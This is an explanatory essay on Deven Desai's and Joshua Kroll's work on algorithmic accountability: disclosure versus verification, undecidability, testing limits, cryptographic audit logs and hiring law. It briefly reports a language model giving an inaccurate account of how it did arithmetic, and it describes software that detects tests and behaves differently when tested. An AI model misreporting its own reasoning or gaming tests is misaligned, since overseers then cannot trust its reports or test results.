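# Deven Desai on algorithmic accountability and the law

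## Desai's work and the case for opening up algorithms

Algorithmic accountability is the area of law and policy concerned with holding companies and governments responsible for decisions they delegate to software. Deven Desai, a law professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has written about it since the mid-2010s, often with computer scientists. The field grew out of a complaint that banks, employers, search engines and welfare agencies were sorting people by methods that outsiders could not inspect. Many legal scholars concluded that the law should require those methods to be disclosed. Desai takes the complaint seriously but doubts that disclosure is the right remedy. His best-known contribution, *Trust But Verify* (2017), written with the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, argues that disclosing code often fails to show whether a system behaves properly.

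Desai came to algorithmic accountability from commercial law. After Yale Law School he worked as a litigator and as in-house counsel at an internet company, then taught at the Thomas Jefferson School of Law in San Diego. Much of his earlier scholarship concerns trademarks and brands. From May 2010 to March 2012 he was academic research counsel at Google, and Georgia Tech says he is the first and only person to have held that post. His *Curriculum Vitae* describes the job as carrying out and expanding the company's research in law, economics and the social sciences, and building its capacity to write about technology policy. Readers may want to take the post into account because Google's search ranking is a main example in the debate over transparency, though he left before he began publishing on algorithmic accountability. He moved to Georgia Tech in 2014, where his co-authors have included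 Rachel Cummings (on privacy), Swati Gupta and Jad Salem (on hiring) and Mark Riedl (on generative AI and copyright). His latest articles deal with AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user.

### A loan decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and the lender's software refuses her. The software follows an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure in which every step is precise enough to need no human guesswork. A simple one might subtract her debts from her income and refuse the loan if the remainder falls below a cutoff. Programmers write such procedures as source code. With a system this simple, anyone who reads code could find the cutoff and see why she was refused.

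Many lenders use a program to derive their lending rule from records of past loans, including who repaid, instead of writing the rule themselves. The program adjusts a large set of numbers until its predictions fit those records. The result is a model learned from data. Its source code may be short and ordinary because the rule is contained in the learned numbers. A demand to "see the algorithm" could therefore mean the code, the learned numbers, the old loan records, the applicant's own file, or the lender's cutoff score.

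Transparency is disclosure of any of these, while accountability is the ability to establish whether the system met its obligations and to make someone answer if it did not. Either can exist without the other. A lender might publish all its code where no regulator enforces lending law, or keep the code secret and still lose in court because its loan refusals broke a statute.

Nobody can establish whether a system met its obligations until someone has stated them. Drawing on computer science, Desai argues in *Algorithms and The Law*, a set of slides from about 2016, that an algorithm is correct only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. His example is sorting numbers into ascending order. A program that merely shuffles 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 will sometimes produce the right order, but it is not a correct sorting program. Neither is a program that sorts that list perfectly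 but crashes whenever a number appears twice, even though it never returns a wrong answer.

By this standard, "do not discriminate" is too vague to be a specification. It might forbid the lender to use race as an input. It might also forbid postcodes, which can track race closely, or require approval rates for different groups to stay within some margin of each other. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so a programmer has to choose among them, knowingly or not, even if the legislature leaves the choice open.

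### Contesting a decision

The case for transparency also begins with the fact that programmers end up settling questions of law. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), wrote about government systems, such as software that cuts off food stamps or keeps people off aeroplanes. American law checks agencies in two ways. If an agency acts against one person, due process entitles that person to notice and a chance to be heard; if it makes a rule for everyone, it generally has to publish the rule and take comments. Citron argues that automated systems do both things at once without either set of safeguards. Programmers alter rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. The altered rule then governs thousands of cases, though no official adopted it and the public had no chance to object.

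Food stamp rules show how easily this happens. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions, some of which refer to further exceptions. A programmer who finds the exceptions hard to encode may be tempted to write only the three-month rule. Something similar happened on a large scale in Colorado, whose benefits system went live in September 2004 and issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated the rules. The state's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent a year after it, when the national rate was about 5.5 per cent.

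Years later, people in Colorado still could not readily tell whether the system had their facts wrong or the law wrong. For appellants, this was perhaps a worse problem than the numbers, because they need to know which error to argue. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. An expert witness could shake that presumption, but the usual constitutional test, from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighs the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. Deciphering a system is very expensive the first time, while the benefit is spread thinly over many later cases, so a court looking at a single claimant will probably refuse to require an expert.

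This seems to methodical readers to be the best evidence for transparency, but it concerns software that applied hand-written rules stored in tables. Someone who knew the benefits law and had access to Colorado's tables could have compared the two and found the mistakes. A model learned from data has no such table. Citron's argument also went beyond publication. She complained that the Colorado and Texas systems kept no audit trails. Without these records of the facts and rules behind each small decision, a reviewer has little to examine.

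Due process binds governments, but the woman refused a loan is dealing with a company. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the due process argument to companies. Using credit scores as their case study, they proposed that people should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions that rest on scores. They pointed out that a borrower can learn roughly how much weight "credit utilization" carries, but not whether using 25 per cent of her limit is better or worse than using 15. They also cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main credit bureaus, and took this as a sign that many assessments are arbitrary.

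That last inference is doubtful. They report that 70 per cent of the spread remained after the bureaus adopted VantageScore, a newer scoring system. If the bureaus were by then using much the same formula, most of the disagreement presumably came from the files they held on each person. Publishing the formula would not have helped with that, though a right to inspect and correct one's file might have.

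Other writers have since called for explanations instead of code. Ashley Deeks argued in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2019 that judges should demand explanations of the results when machine-learning systems come up in their cases. An explanation may be more useful than code to an applicant who has been refused, provided it is true.

### Finding discrimination

A lender can discriminate without intending to. Suppose its model gives low scores to people in migratory or low-paid service work. If most of those workers belong to racial minorities, the model penalises those minorities even though nothing in the code mentions race. Citron and Pasquale also describe a feedback loop in which people who face discrimination have more trouble paying bills, their late payments enter the scoring model as neutral facts about reliability, and the next refusal looks objective. They wrote that one would need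 the source code, the programmers' notes and the algorithms to know for certain whether human bias has entered a score, and the scorers guard all of these as trade secrets.

But outsiders had noticed the disparities without any of that, by comparing results across groups. They could not identify the cause or the person responsible from the results alone. Citron mentions an automated loan program that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. It marked applicants down for living in certain neighbourhoods, such as poor or high-crime ones. Their study did not establish whether the bias came from a programmer or a policymaker, which anyone who wants to hold a person to account needs to know.

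Litigation has sometimes given outsiders partial access to algorithms. The insurer Allstate paid a multi-million-dollar settlement over a credit-scoring procedure that, plaintiffs said, had led to discrimination against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. It also agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models. This arrangement gave a few qualified people access and the power to insist on changes, without making the code public. Citron and Pasquale proposed something similar for regulators, whom they would allow to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy. Their proposal does not fit some critics' picture of transparency advocates as people who expect ordinary citizens to read source code.

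### The one-way mirror

Frank Pasquale's larger argument is about power. In Joseph and Pasquale (2014), he told the poet and law professor Lawrence Joseph that his project began with a contrarian hunch about search engines, at a time when the main policy question about Google seemed to be how to keep law out of its way. In *The Black Box Society*, which took ten years, Pasquale (2015) compares the modern economy to a one-way mirror, because companies record what people buy, read and search for, while people learn almost nothing about how companies use the record. According to a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission filed in 2008, one credit card company marked customers down as credit risks for paying for marriage counselling, under a rule the customers had never heard of and so could not object to.

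Pasquale argues that people created this imbalance, largely through law. Some firms simply keep their methods secret. Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements oblige insiders to keep quiet, and a firm that must respond to an investigator can still hide the answer in a mass of documents, for instance by delivering 30 million pages. He calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". When Google's video search ranks YouTube, which Google owns, above its rivals, the ranking may reflect self-interest or an honest judgement of quality. Pasquale says outsiders can only guess which it is as long as the method stays secret.

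He also says repeatedly that "transparency is not enough", and he treats disclosure as a step towards intelligibility. Banks responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. When that happens, he would have regulators limit the complexity, even by forbidding deals too complex to explain.

Much depends here on the word "remediable", which reviewers criticized. A post on the LSE blog quotes one of them, David Auerbach, as saying that "even those on the inside can't control the effects of their algorithms". Pasquale thought that with technology companies, secrecy matters more than complexity. That is more plausible for ranking rules that engineers tune by hand than for a learned model, because engineers who can see every number in the model may still struggle to explain one result.

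Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Transparency's AI Problem* (Knight Institute, 2021), a more recent defence of openness, focuses on the fact that governments buy much of their AI, rather than on what experts can understand. Of 157 AI uses in federal agencies, nearly half came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it covers only records an agency controls and exempts trade secrets, so the public usually can't obtain a vendor's code. Bloch-Wehba wants agencies to write openness into their contracts.

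Bloch-Wehba argues that the technical literature has shifted attention away from who chose the rules and whether the public had any say. An influential article by Kroll and several colleagues treats accountability as showing why a feature is necessary and how it serves a policy goal. On that account, she objects, a good deal of secrecy is acceptable as long as the people affected can have adequate assurance that someone followed the rules. Her objection would hold even if every technical criticism of disclosure were right. It is weaker on whether disclosure in practice reaches the public she has in mind, since she concedes that businesses file the overwhelming majority of information requests.

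### When there is no agreed right answer

Lending decisions can be checked against whether borrowers repay and against statutes that prohibit some grounds for refusal. News and search results are harder to check. Two people who search for "nuclear energy" may want different things, and the same person may want something else next month. If a result is correct only relative to a specification, it is not obvious who could write one for them.

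Desai's *Exploration and Exploitation* (*Loyola University Chicago Law Journal*, 2015) approaches this through the theory of learning. The title refers to the standard dilemma of whether to stay with a solution that works or try others that might work better. A news service can keep showing a reader the kind of story she always clicks (exploitation) or sometimes show her something untested (exploration). If it never explores, it gets stuck with a result that is better only than similar alternatives, and a rival that kept experimenting will overtake it.

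Desai applied this to two complaints of the time. One was the "filter bubble", the fear that personalised services show people only what they already agree with. The other was that search engines keep competing shopping sites from view. He thought both complaints had a good aim, getting new information to people, but that the critics had misunderstood how providers and users behave, since both filter in order to learn and both have to keep changing. A regulator who set the proper mix of results would prevent it from changing as it should.

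This argument is persuasive about why search results have no single right order. But it is reassuring only if there is competition, and rivals can overtake an incumbent only if they have enough users to experiment on. Pasquale worried that a search service could hide a cheaper shop from its users. They may abandon a service that bores them, but are less likely to leave over a hidden shop because they never learn that it was there.

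Later research generally supports Desai on filter bubbles. Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* reports a study in *Nature* which found that Google showed Democrats and Republicans results that differed little in ideology, and that the two groups diverged more in what they chose to click. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's existing beliefs shape their search terms, and that the narrow results limit how far they change their minds. This was true of ChatGPT as well as Google. The narrowing therefore starts largely with the user. But prompting users to correct for it had little effect, so Leung and Urminsky tested their own search tools that return broader results. The breadth of results is therefore partly the provider's choice, even where no single answer is correct,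 and it is fair to ask the provider to defend that choice.

Desai disagrees with Citron, Pasquale and Bloch-Wehba about whether seeing how a system works lets the public hold its owner to account. The three argue, in different ways, that people cannot hold an institution accountable for a system it can legally hide from them. Desai replies that people could inspect the system and still be unable to tell whether it did what it should.

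## Why disclosing and testing code may not show how it behaves

In *Trust But Verify* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2017), Desai and Kroll argue that large systems depend on more data than anyone could usefully publish, and on hard-to-explain rules that a program inferred from those data. They add that, mathematically, no general method can answer some questions about what a program will do, even if all its code is public. In such cases disclosure may create what Desai's slides call "the illusion of clarity". People who believe they can check a system may stop asking for evidence that it works.

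A court case from the same year gives them some support. In September 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked a federal court to unseal the source code of a DNA analysis program used in thousands of cases, arguing that its design might have sent innocent people to prison. The judge agreed a month later. According to NYU ITP's *a case for clarity in the age of algorithmic injustice*, the code meant nothing to the general public, who learned its implications from a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science. Publication alone did little for ordinary readers, but one competent person with access to the code could explain what was at stake, which is a good argument for giving such people access.

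Several writers have raised similar doubts about disclosure without using mathematics, so a reader who rejects the mathematical argument can still accept their points. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) objects that the usual proposal, disclosing a model's variables and their weights, leaves out the training data. For example, a loan applicant might learn that a lender's model counts job tenure heavily and still not know that the training data omitted everyone the lender had turned away.

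### The halting problem

The mathematical argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others loop forever. No checker can take every program, together with the input it will receive, and always report correctly whether it will finish. A University of Illinois course page proves this using a program called "paradox", which is renamed Contrary in the version below.

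1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It always answers either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that contains a copy of the checker. Contrary takes the text of any program and asks the checker what that program would do if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.
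4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops for ever. If the checker predicts that Contrary will run for ever, Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it was not perfect.

A programmer could patch the checker to recognise Contrary, but someone could then build a new Contrary around the patched version. Desai and Kroll think the proof matters for transparency because it holds even though the checker has the full text of everything it examines.

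The same obstacle arises in determining whether a program will ever do something forbidden, which lawyers usually care about more than whether it stops. Suppose a wrapper runs a program in a sealed simulation, where its output has no outside effect, and refuses a loan because of the applicant's race only if the simulated program stops. The wrapper then does the forbidden thing exactly when the inner program stops. Applying a perfect checker for racial refusals to the wrapper would therefore reveal whether the inner program stops, which no checker can determine for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper about deciding which AI agents to let through a gate, uses a similar construction by Alfonseca and colleagues, with a harmful action in place of the racial refusal.

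Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Such properties are undecidable, which means no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example of whether a program adds one to a number.

Desai applies this to the law by proposing to treat unlawful discrimination as a kind of crash, which programmers want to avoid but can't be certain they have excluded. No tool can detect every possible crash in every program, so he concludes that testing an algorithm to show that it does not discriminate is "unworkable".

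### What the proof leaves open

That conclusion does not follow. Turing proved that every checker fails on some program, not that any one program defeats every checker, so a given lender's software may be easy to check. For example, anyone who can read code could quickly prove that the simple debts-and-income program described earlier contains no loops and never reads the applicant's race.

A program that accompanies *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) illustrates the difference. The user gives it an equation, and it searches through the whole numbers for a solution, stopping if it finds one. The code is public, yet no analyser can determine correctly, for every equation, whether the search will end, though an analyser often can for a particular equation. For example, the search never ends for x² = 4y² + 2, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1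 when divided by 4, while the right-hand side leaves 2. The search does end for x² = 61y² + 1, with x and y both above zero, but the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Someone who knew the relevant algebra could tell that this search ends without running the program, but someone who only watched it try the first few million values would probably guess that it never does.

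Programmers can also avoid the problem by writing restricted programs, for instance with only fixed-length loops, so that every program must stop. Alternatively, the checker can be allowed to answer "unknown", so that it passes a program only when it can prove the program safe. A regulator can treat "unknown" as a refusal, though some safe programs will then fail. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* states this limit in its title, but a regulator may be content with certifying enough of them.

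Desai and Kroll concede much of this. On a slide headed "Not a Free Pass", Desai says only that a general, external testing tool may not be available. He then allows that computer science can sometimes offer a complete guarantee that something is true of programs built for analysis. That grants the point about design and, by implication, the point about checking a particular program. He does not discuss checkers that return "unknown", though nothing he says excludes them. Desai and Kroll are also more cautious in the article than in the slides, claiming correctly that the exact behaviour of an algorithm *sometimes* escapes testing and analysis.

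Desai also writes in the slides that it can be impossible to test whether a system produced an outcome that has already happened. This looks wrong, because a finished run took a finite number of steps, and anyone with the same program, the same input and a record of any random choices can repeat it. If a lender can't do this for last year's refusals, the reason is poor record-keeping, not Turing's proof.

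The most damaging criticism is that the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory and time. A typical scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and performs a fixed number of calculations to produce a score, so it always stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites work by Melo and colleagues showing that exact evaluation is possible for restricted architectures with inputs of fixed length, and its own results for finite models agree. None of these researchers was answering Desai and Kroll, but their point applies to most of the software that worried the transparency advocates. In principle, one could test such a system on every possible input.

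The theorem gives buyers a reason to distrust anyone who sells a tool for vetting all software. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends it to students for this purpose, arguing that program-analysis tools can never give total guarantees and that it is false to claim they do. This is fair for claims about arbitrary programs, but a vendor who has proved one fact about one program can state that fact without qualification.

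### How much a test can establish

Testers can rarely try every input. If a lender asks 30 yes-or-no questions, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets of answers. At 1,000 tests a second, a tester could try them all in about 12 days. With 60 questions, the same job would take more than 36 million years, and real applications also contain incomes, dates and free text. The number of possible inputs is a better reason for Desai and Kroll's pessimism than the halting problem is.

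The tester in this illustration is doing black-box testing, so she can only feed the program inputs and observe its outputs. She seldom needs to test every case. Suppose she draws 3,000 applications at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible applications, so the method works as well for 60 questions as for 30.

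Her result holds only for the kind of application she sampled. If she sampled last year's applicants in one city, she has learned little about farmers. A failure rate just under 0.1 per cent could also mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million decisions, perhaps all in one small group. If a fault affects one applicant in 100,000, 3,000 tests would miss it about 97 times in 100.

She also has to recognise a failure. To find out whether the program uses race directly, she can submit the same application twice with only the race changed. But a gap between two groups' approval rates is visible only in the totals. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, discusses ProPublica's review of COMPAS, a risk score that courts use in bail decisions. The score wrongly predicted re-arrest nearly twice as often for black arrestees as for white arrestees. Looking for a faulty line of code would not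 have revealed this disparity, because, as Kroll explains, it follows mathematically from the local arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

In white-box testing, the tester can also read the code and inspect the program's workings, which helps find faults that sampling misses. Suppose the lender's software is written to specifically refuse one exact combination of the 30 answers. Three thousand random tests have roughly a 1 in 360,000 chance of hitting that combination, while a careful reader may notice the instruction immediately. But the reader can't be sure that the lender runs the code it handed over, and a learned model stores its behavior as numbers instead of instructions she could read.

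Researchers have begun to make some sense of those numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one. Kroll had warned that explanations of software risk being "just-so" stories, and the team could recognise this one only because it had traced the model's internal steps. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Work of this kind in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the claim that nobody can understand a learned model, but it is still far from proving that a large model will never do some forbidden thing.

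### Systems that change or detect a test

Either kind of test is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. A 2016 blog post by Kroll and his co-authors, *accountable algorithms*, mentions cars whose control software detected emissions testing and reconfigured the car to pass. Volkswagen's diesel cars, the famous case, ran cleanly in the laboratory but polluted outside it, so no number of laboratory tests could show how they behaved in ordinary driving. Reading the code might expose the trick, but only if the manufacturer supplies the code the cars actually run and hasn't disguised the relevant part. Software can cheat only on tests it can recognise, however, and researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from cars on the road.

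If a lender retrains its model every night, Monday's code and test results are evidence only about Monday's model, even if the lender hides nothing. Desai asks whether the law should confine learning systems to areas that are not sensitive. A less drastic rule would require the lender to freeze and test each version before using it, since a model that changes every night is a series of fixed programs. Frequent testing costs money, however, and a frozen model can also go wrong. Kroll points out that the world may change so that the assumptions behind the original data no longer hold. A model trained on borrowers in a boom may misjudge borrowers in a recession, even though its software hasn't changed.

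### Is any system inscrutable?

A year after *Trust But Verify*, Kroll wrote that the mechanisms of a system's operation "can always be examined and explained". This mostly reflects a change of opponent, not a reversal of his earlier view. He and Desai had been answering people who wanted to see the code. Now he was answering technologists who say they "cannot" know why their system does what it does, and the critics who believe them. He argues that somebody decided the system was good enough to use and must have had reasons, which outsiders can examine even if nobody can follow the calculation. Aircraft software is complicated too, yet its makers give firm guarantees of safety. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to apply machine learning to whatever data it has without asking what the result should capture, because the company has then chosen not to understand its product.

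Kroll still accepts the mathematics. He cites the 2017 article for the "fundamental technical limits" on software analysis and accepts that some programs may be "difficult or impossible to examine", but says designers can avoid these limits. The two articles are therefore compatible, because a finished program may be impossible to check and its maker may still be to blame for building it that way. Kroll's "always" seems to conflict with his "impossible", though, and is probably best read as an exaggeration.

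The difference in emphasis matters because a company could quote the 2017 article to excuse its ignorance of its own system, but not the 2018 one. Kroll also wants more disclosure than the critics who ask only for code and data. He wants companies to reveal who set a system's requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Bloch-Wehba, who complained that technical writers had overlooked who chose the rules, could agree with most of that.

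In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and so are better risks. An inspector could find this correlation in the model, and it would be real, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up to get a loan. Kroll thinks the lender should have rejected such a model during validation. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use a related idea to argue for disclosure. They would base the duty to disclose on how accurate a decision-maker's proxies are and how its errors are distributed, and they argue that worries about gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving behaviour.

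Kroll's argument is weaker where the reasons for using a system are poor or unrecorded. He admits that badly documented development is "remarkably common", and that the people who need design records for a review generally can't get them. His advertising example also weakens his case. Advertising companies maintain their systems because those systems are profitable, even when it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. That profit doesn't help a woman who wants to know whether an employer's advertisement was unlawfully kept from her. The argument is harder still to apply to general-purpose language models, since their developers could not list every purpose people will use them for, let alone establish that the model is fit for each.

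Designing for inspection also comes too late for software already in use. Desai lists search engines, spam filters and social media feeds among the systems not built for evaluation, and adds malware, whose author may be unknown. Many of these systems can be tested only from the outside, and the testing has to continue as they change.

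## Requirements, evidence and audits as the alternative

Desai and Kroll want the law to require a specification and then evidence that the system met it. Companies have to build their software in a way that produces this evidence, since outsiders may be unable to extract it afterwards. In his slides, Desai suggests asking a company to commit that it built its software in a specific way, and then verifying that it did. Most of the methods for this come from *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which Kroll wrote with Joanna Huey and five others, but without Desai. Its minimum standard is "procedural regularity", which means that the decision-maker announced rules and applied them consistently.

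### A loan decision that leaves evidence

Suppose the lender accepts two requirements: it will use the same scoring rule for every applicant in a given month, and the rule will not take race as an input. Before the month begins, it makes a cryptographic commitment to the rule. It feeds the rule's file and a long random number that serves as a key into a published mathematical function that returns a short string of characters. It then publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.

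Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the string, and the lender cannot feasibly find a different rule and key that produce the same string. If a court later orders the lender to hand over the rule and the key, anyone can recompute the string and see whether the lender has swapped a discriminatory rule for a clean one. The random key protects secrets that are easy to guess. If the lender committed to a cutoff score between 300 and 850 without a key, an outsider could compute the strings for all 551 possible cutoffs and see which one matched.

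A commitment doesn't stop the lender from committing to meaningless data or pretending to lose the key. The court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not how. It could presume that the missing information was unfavorable to the lender, as American courts may when a party destroys electronic evidence. Kroll, Huey and colleagues prefer to avoid this situation with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

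In a common teaching example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

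For each applicant, the lender publishes separate commitments to its rule, the applicant's data and the decision. It then proves that this rule, run on this data, gives this decision. The woman it refused could have an expert check the proof without seeing the rule. The lender can prove some other facts this way, such as that her score would have been the same if her sex had been different.

The lender keeps these commitments and proofs for every decision as an audit log. If every decision in March has the same commitment to a rule, the lender used one rule in March. A regulator with reason to look closer can order the lender to open particular entries, and the lender can't rewrite them first.

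With these tools, a lender could prove its compliance without revealing its formula, which weakens the appeals to trade secrecy that Cofone and Strandburg distrust. Kroll, Huey and colleagues suggest that the law might encourage companies to use them by requiring those that don't to show their code and data to a court. They admit that the methods can be inefficient for some applications.

The proof would still be valid if the woman's credit file wrongly recorded a default or if the lender's rule were cruel, because it concerns the calculation and not the truth of the data or the merits of the rule. LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* warns that enthusiasm for AI-driven lending can obscure troubling dynamics in finance, and cites newspaper reports linking mobile loans to domestic disarray, violence and suicide. A lender could show that it had applied its rule faithfully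 to each of those borrowers. Kroll and his co-authors accept that a program may match its specification perfectly even when the specification is unlawful or bad policy.

### Public and private systems

In *Trust But Verify*, Desai and Kroll set different requirements depending on who runs the system, with the strictest for public systems, because governments owe people fair procedures. *Accountable Algorithms* uses the example of the lottery through which the US State Department awards diversity visas. A losing applicant has no way to tell whether the draw was fair. The paper proposes deriving all the randomness in the draw from one recorded starting number, the seed, so that others can rerun it. Officials who controlled the seed could try thousands and keep one that favoured their friends, so the seed should combine numbers from several sources, including some that the officials don't control.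 In one case of insider rigging, an employee of an American lottery association went to prison after installing software on the machine that drew the numbers and buying winning tickets.

Where a private industry already has a regulator, as the car industry does, the regulator can state the requirement and ask for evidence that it is met. The lender's case is much the same, because federal law already forbids racial discrimination in credit. For other private systems, Desai and Kroll rely more on companies' interest in being trusted, and they treat constantly changing services, such as search, as a harder case. This division is sensible, but it leaves the search and social media companies that first worried Pasquale with the fewest demands to meet.

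Their proposals for legislation include protection for whistleblowers and a right to sue in the public interest, both intended to expose deliberate wrongdoing in software design. These measures suit a case like Volkswagen's, where insiders knew about the trick. *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (Bloch-Wehba, 2023) also calls for broader whistleblower protection. But Bloch-Wehba treats whistleblowers as a significant but incomplete source of information, because they disclose selectively and companies have enormous discretion over how to respond.

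### Writing the specification

All of this needs a specification, and legislatures seldom write one that a programmer could use. Kroll, Huey and colleagues give several reasons: a vague bill may win a majority that a precise one would lose, legislators can't foresee every situation, and sometimes they want agencies or courts to experiment. American courts then fill the gaps one dispute at a time.

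The choice must be made when the software is written, before any dispute arises, so the programmer makes it if nobody else does. Kroll and his co-authors, like Citron, object to this, partly because the programmer probably knows little about the policy. They propose that agencies publish guidance for developers and that statutes list properties the software must provably have. They also suggest that a program's authority to decide should expire unless someone reviews it.

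They, in turn, warn computer scientists not to expect a complete specification and advise them to build systems that a court can review later. This is probably their best answer to the problem of vague law. A log that lets a judge rerun a lender's decision is useful even if she reads the statute in a way nobody had in mind when the lender wrote its rule.

Proving that a system meets its specification doesn't help when people disagree about values. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll accepts that people contest values such as fairness, that these values are hard to state as concretely as engineers need, and that choosing a design to embody them is political. If the public can't agree on what fair lending requires, the lender's specification will record the lender's answer, and the cryptography will prove that the lender followed it. Bloch-Wehba's complaint that technical writers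 neglect who chose the rules is strongest here.

### Hiring when scores are uncertain

Desai's work with the computer scientists Swati Gupta and Jad Salem is his most detailed attempt to turn a legal requirement into a procedure. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently because of race or sex (disparate treatment). It also restricts neutral-looking practices that disproportionately screen out one group (disparate impact). An employer that tries to correct a disparate impact may commit disparate treatment.

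*Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023) gives Microsoft as an example. In 2020 the Labor Department questioned whether the company's plan to double its number of black managers and senior staff was discriminatory. At about the same time, the department announced that Microsoft would pay $3 million over disparities in its hiring of Asian applicants.

Many lawyers took *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) to mean that employers could do nothing about this. New Haven had spent $100,000 on experts to design promotion exams for firefighters, and gave candidates three months to study. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, against 6 of 19 black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the race of those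 who passed and lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, read *Ricci* as a case about timing. The firefighters had studied for an exam and passed it before the city discarded the results. The Court did not object to the design stage, when the exam's designers interviewed extra minority firefighters to avoid unintentionally favouring white candidates. An employer designing a screening program is at that same stage, before any applicant has prepared for it. *Accountable Algorithms* had made much the same point, that building in non-discrimination at the start is legally safer than correcting results afterwards.

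They would build the margin of error into the ranking. If a test is accurate to within 5 points, a score of 82 stands for a range from 77 to 87, a score of 79 for 74 to 84, and a score of 65 for 60 to 70. The ranges for 82 and 79 overlap, so the employer can't rank those two candidates. Both ranges are above the range for 65, so both candidates rank above the one who scored 65. Mathematicians call this a partially ordered set, or poset, because some pairs have an order and others don't. An employer with one interview to offer could draw lots between the candidates who scored 82 and 79, or look at other evidence about them.

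This is different from sorting candidates into grades. If three candidates score 82, 75 and 68 with the same margin, the range for 75 overlaps with both of the others, but the range for 82 (77 to 87) doesn't overlap with the range for 68 (63 to 73). Grades can't express this, because putting the 75 in the same grade as each of the others would put all three candidates in one grade and hide the gap between 82 and 68.

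The margins can also differ between candidates. In an example from Salem and colleagues, a model trained on few nonbinary applicants can place one of them, Max, only between 80 and 90, while it places Adam between 85 and 87. The employer therefore can't rank Max below Adam, and Max benefits from the uncertainty.

Courts have allowed something similar. In *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the promotion of a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. The minimum score was 70, and her sex was one of several factors in the decision. In 1983, a federal appeals court approved grouping candidates into zones based on an exam's margin of error. But Salem and colleagues concede that the court cases on such score bands involved the same band width for everyone.

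Unequal margins are legally riskier. Suppose two candidates both score 79 and face a rival whose range runs from 83 to 89. The candidate with a margin of 3 points reaches 82 at best and ranks below the rival. The candidate with a margin of 8 reaches 87, which is within the rival's range, and so does not rank below the rival. If the employer set the wider margin because of the candidate's race, race has changed the result. Salem and colleagues suggest that an outside vendor could calculate the ranking so that the employer never handles the protected information, but a court probably wouldn't care who calculated it.

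They also acknowledge that two defensible methods may yield different ranges, and so different interviewees, and that a cautious hiring committee may take a wide range as a reason to reject someone. An employer may also have to stop using race-aware methods once its own workforce is balanced, and it may be unclear when that happens. They advise employers to document and justify every choice so that an auditor can check it. Drawing lots also requires evidence, since an employer could repeat the draw until it liked the names. A seed like the one proposed for the visa lottery would prevent that.

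### American law since the hiring papers

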